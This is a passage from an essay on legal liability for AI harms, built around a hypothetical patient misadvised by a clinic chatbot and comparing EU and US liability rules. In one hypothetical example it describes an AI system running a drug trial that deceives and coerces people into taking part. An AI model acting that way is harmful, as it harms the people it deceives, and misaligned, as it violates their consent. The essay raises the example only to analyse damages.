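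Ramakrishnan's inference imposes a smaller tax because a careful company can rebut it, though it may have to pay for a trial first. None of this helps Ana, because she can already prove carelessness by pointing to the switch, and the inference leaves her 45% unchanged.

### A presumption of causation

Geistfeld makes the best case for easing the proof of causation itself. In the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), he argues that if nobody can prove causation under the ordinary rules, the company in effect owes no duty and the victim has "a right without a remedy". He adds that courts can't simply give plaintiffs "a free pass".

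Fernández Llorca and colleagues likewise concluded from their robot cases that legislators should ease the victim's burden of proof. The EU has now done so for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 (a corrigendum changed the date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*). Member states must write the rules into national law by December 9 of that year. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published draft bills.

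The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but she gets some help:

- **Disclosure of evidence (Article 9).** If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets.
- **Presumption of a defect (Article 10(2)).** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
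- **Presumption of a causal link (Article 10(3)).** Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty (Article 10(4)).** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

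Ana could probably use Article 10(3), because disability from late treatment is a typical result of a medical chatbot failing to pass on emergencies. The defendant can rebut the presumption, and the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, which could decide her case. Irish courts use the balance of probabilities. If the defendant shows a 55% chance that she would have been disabled anyway, it has probably rebutted the presumption, and she loses. In Germany, a party rebutting a statutory presumption normally has to convince the judge, with something much closer to certainty, that the presumed fact is false. A 55% chance would not be enough, so Ana would win.

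A presumption of causation also gives companies a reason to keep logs, test results and old versions of the model, because they would need them to disprove causation. Article 9 strengthens this incentive, because a defendant that cannot or will not produce evidence risks a presumption against it.

### When an EU deployer counts as a manufacturer

The directive mainly covers manufacturers, so the clinics' liability under it depends on whether they count as manufacturers. They do if they had the chatbot designed for them and offer it under their own name, or if they put their name or trademark on another company's chatbot and so present themselves as its manufacturer.

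A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Switching off the alert might not qualify, because a developer that supplies the switch has arguably consented to its use and would then remain responsible. A clinic that bypassed the alert against the developer's instructions would be more likely to count as a manufacturer.

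If the clinics only use another company's branded chatbot while treating patients, the directive probably doesn't cover them. In a similar case, *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery at a French hospital. The EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive did not govern the hospital's liability, because the hospital was providing a service and had not made the mattress. French law could still hold it liable without fault. But in *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital authority had itself made the fluid that ruined a donor kidney, and the court held that product liability applied.

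Defendants will also cite *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive counts software as a product but not the mere content of digital files. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect in the software or just as information.

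If Ana sued a manufacturer, the telephone nurse's mistake could not reduce her award, because under Article 13 a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Ana's own fault could still reduce the award.

The European Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have been more useful against deployers. Its 2022 proposal included a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. In 2025, the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The presumption would not have been enough for Ana's claim to succeed, since she would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. It would have replaced the 93% link in her causal chain, leaving 80% × 60%, or 48%. Each country's own law therefore still mostly governs claims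 against deployers that only provide a service.

### Strict liability

Weil argues that developers create risks for other people and should bear the cost when those risks cause harm. Negligence requires companies only to follow established safety practices, whereas strict liability makes them pay for all the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to invent better practices. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts, because they would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

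Because some disasters would be too large to compensate, he would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

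That is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court warned that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil acknowledges that courts resist such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. His method also fails if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede the catastrophe.

A hospital running the trial probably could not have estimated the 0.2%, because it could not inspect the model. Deployers are also badly placed to develop better ways of training models. The best argument for making them strictly liable is that they can put pressure on developers, for example by buying from a safer one or demanding an indemnity. Large hospital groups might manage that. In a one-page case for its model legislation, the Future of Life Institute (2026) claims that developers already use their contracts to push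 liability onto smaller companies, which suggests that many deployers cannot exert that pressure.

The Future of Life Institute's two model bills would affect deployers differently. Its strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) covers catastrophic harm and is aimed at developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would impose joint and several liability across the whole AI supply chain, which could leave a clinic paying for a bankrupt developer's mistakes.

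AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that penalties aimed at AI users will deter adoption and favour large organisations over start-ups and nonprofits. This is a fair criticism of rules that treat a chatbot's errors more harshly than a receptionist's carelessness, but a weak objection to ordinary negligence, which already applies to both. In an abstract on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, Geistfeld objects more broadly that strict liability for companies that sell AI would make insurance a substantially more expensive way of compensating the injured, a cost that supporters of strict liability leave out.

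### Which standards change Ana's result

Strict liability removes the argument about carelessness, which Ana was already likely to win. If the clinics are liable for the unsafe answer, her figure rises only to 48%. It could fall if the law instead made deployers liable for running a medical chatbot at all, because the comparison would then be with a world without one. If there is a 60% chance that she would have phoned the clinic in that world and heard the right advice, her figure becomes 60% × 80% × 60%, or about 29%.

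| Standard | Chance that the wrong caused the injury | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 45% | Loses |
| Malfunction inference | 45% | Loses |
| Presumption that the fault caused the output (the withdrawn EU proposal) | 48% | Loses |
| Presumption that she would have gone to hospital (the heeding presumption) | 56% | Wins |
| Presumption of the whole causal link, rebuttable on the balance of probabilities | 45%, so the defendant can rebut it | Loses |
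| Presumption of the whole causal link, rebuttable only by near-certain proof | 45%, so the defendant cannot rebut it | Wins |
| Strict liability for the unsafe answer | 48% | Loses |
| Strict liability for running the chatbot | 29% | Loses |

Presuming one link helps Ana more than presuming all of them, because the heeding presumption sets aside the 20% chance that she would have stayed at home, unless the clinics have evidence about Ana herself. Presuming the whole link only makes the clinics prove what the averages already show. That broader presumption would help her more if the averages were unreliable. For example, if no study covered patients on blood thinners, the clinics might be unable to show that she would probably have been disabled anyway.

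### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system and this caused the harm. Ana would argue that switching off the alert was a substantial modification. The clinics would reply that they had used a setting the developer supplied. Even if Ana won that argument, her figure would stay at 45%.

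Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help the victims of an AI agent that steals from strangers. It would not give Ana a claim against the clinics, because they are deployers, not developers, and because she was using the chatbot herself and so was not a third party.

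Congress had enacted neither by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act lapses when the new Congress begins in January unless it passes before then.

Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped design, deals with deployers more directly. As Weil describes it, the developer pays when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. This protects a deployer that could not have known about a hidden flaw, but it would not protect the clinics, which could foresee missed emergencies.

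### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024 (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The project covers bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are drafting the text with about 60 advisers, including general counsel from leading AI companies. Courts have issued too few AI rulings to restate, so the drafters are working out what existing tort principles imply for AI. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, though courts may cite the drafts earlier.

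The plan is to start with companies that provide AI and leave people who use it for later. The clinics' patient chatbot would then probably belong in the first part, and a hospital's internal scheduling tool in the second.

Geistfeld would give each company duties that match what it can control. The developer chooses the training data, so it would have to choose carefully. A company that retrains the model on its own data would have a similar duty for that data. The duty to monitor would fall mainly on whoever runs the service. The clinics' main duties would therefore concern the alert and the review of conversations, while the developer would be responsible for most of the model's hidden flaws.

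He also suggests that where an AI agent replaces a human worker, courts could judge its behaviour as they would a reasonable person's, without needing to look inside the model. If a court compared Ana's chatbot with a competent nurse, the advice to rest would itself be the careless act, and her figure would be 48%. The court would still have to decide causation. When Geistfeld gave the interview in May 2026, the causation rules had not yet been worked through, and he expects them to be among the hardest and most contentious. He thinks some cases will need targeted strict liability.

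### One rule or several

Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* argues that scholars have worried too much about opacity. Courts can judge whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its answer. They think the harder question is whether one rule can cover AI's many different uses. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the setting.

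This flexibility leads to more disputes about which category applies. The clinics' chatbot might fall under one rule if it is free for patients and another if it is a $15 subscription. But a single rule would treat a developer that trained a model and a clinic that switched off an alert as if they had made the same kind of decision.

Sharkey's earlier work offers a way to tell them apart by putting liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, as a review in Jotwell explains. In Ana's case that was the clinics, which only had to leave the alert on. The developer would be liable for a flaw that only retraining could fix.

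That points towards negligence as the basic rule for deployers. Their mistakes are usually decisions about settings, staff and patients, which a court can examine with ordinary evidence. Deciding when to add a presumption of causation is harder. Accuracy alone can't settle it, because both rules can be far off. If 100 patients like Ana sued over $90 million of harm, they would recover nothing under ordinary negligence and $200 million under the heeding presumption.

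A better reason is that the deployer sometimes creates the uncertainty. Nobody knows whether Ana would have obeyed a call from the clinic, because the clinics made sure that the call never came. It is fair to make them bear that doubt, just as it would be if they had deleted the log and left the chatbot's answers in doubt. But the clinics did nothing to obscure how often prompt treatment works, so Ana should still have to prove that. On this approach her figure is 56%, so she wins.
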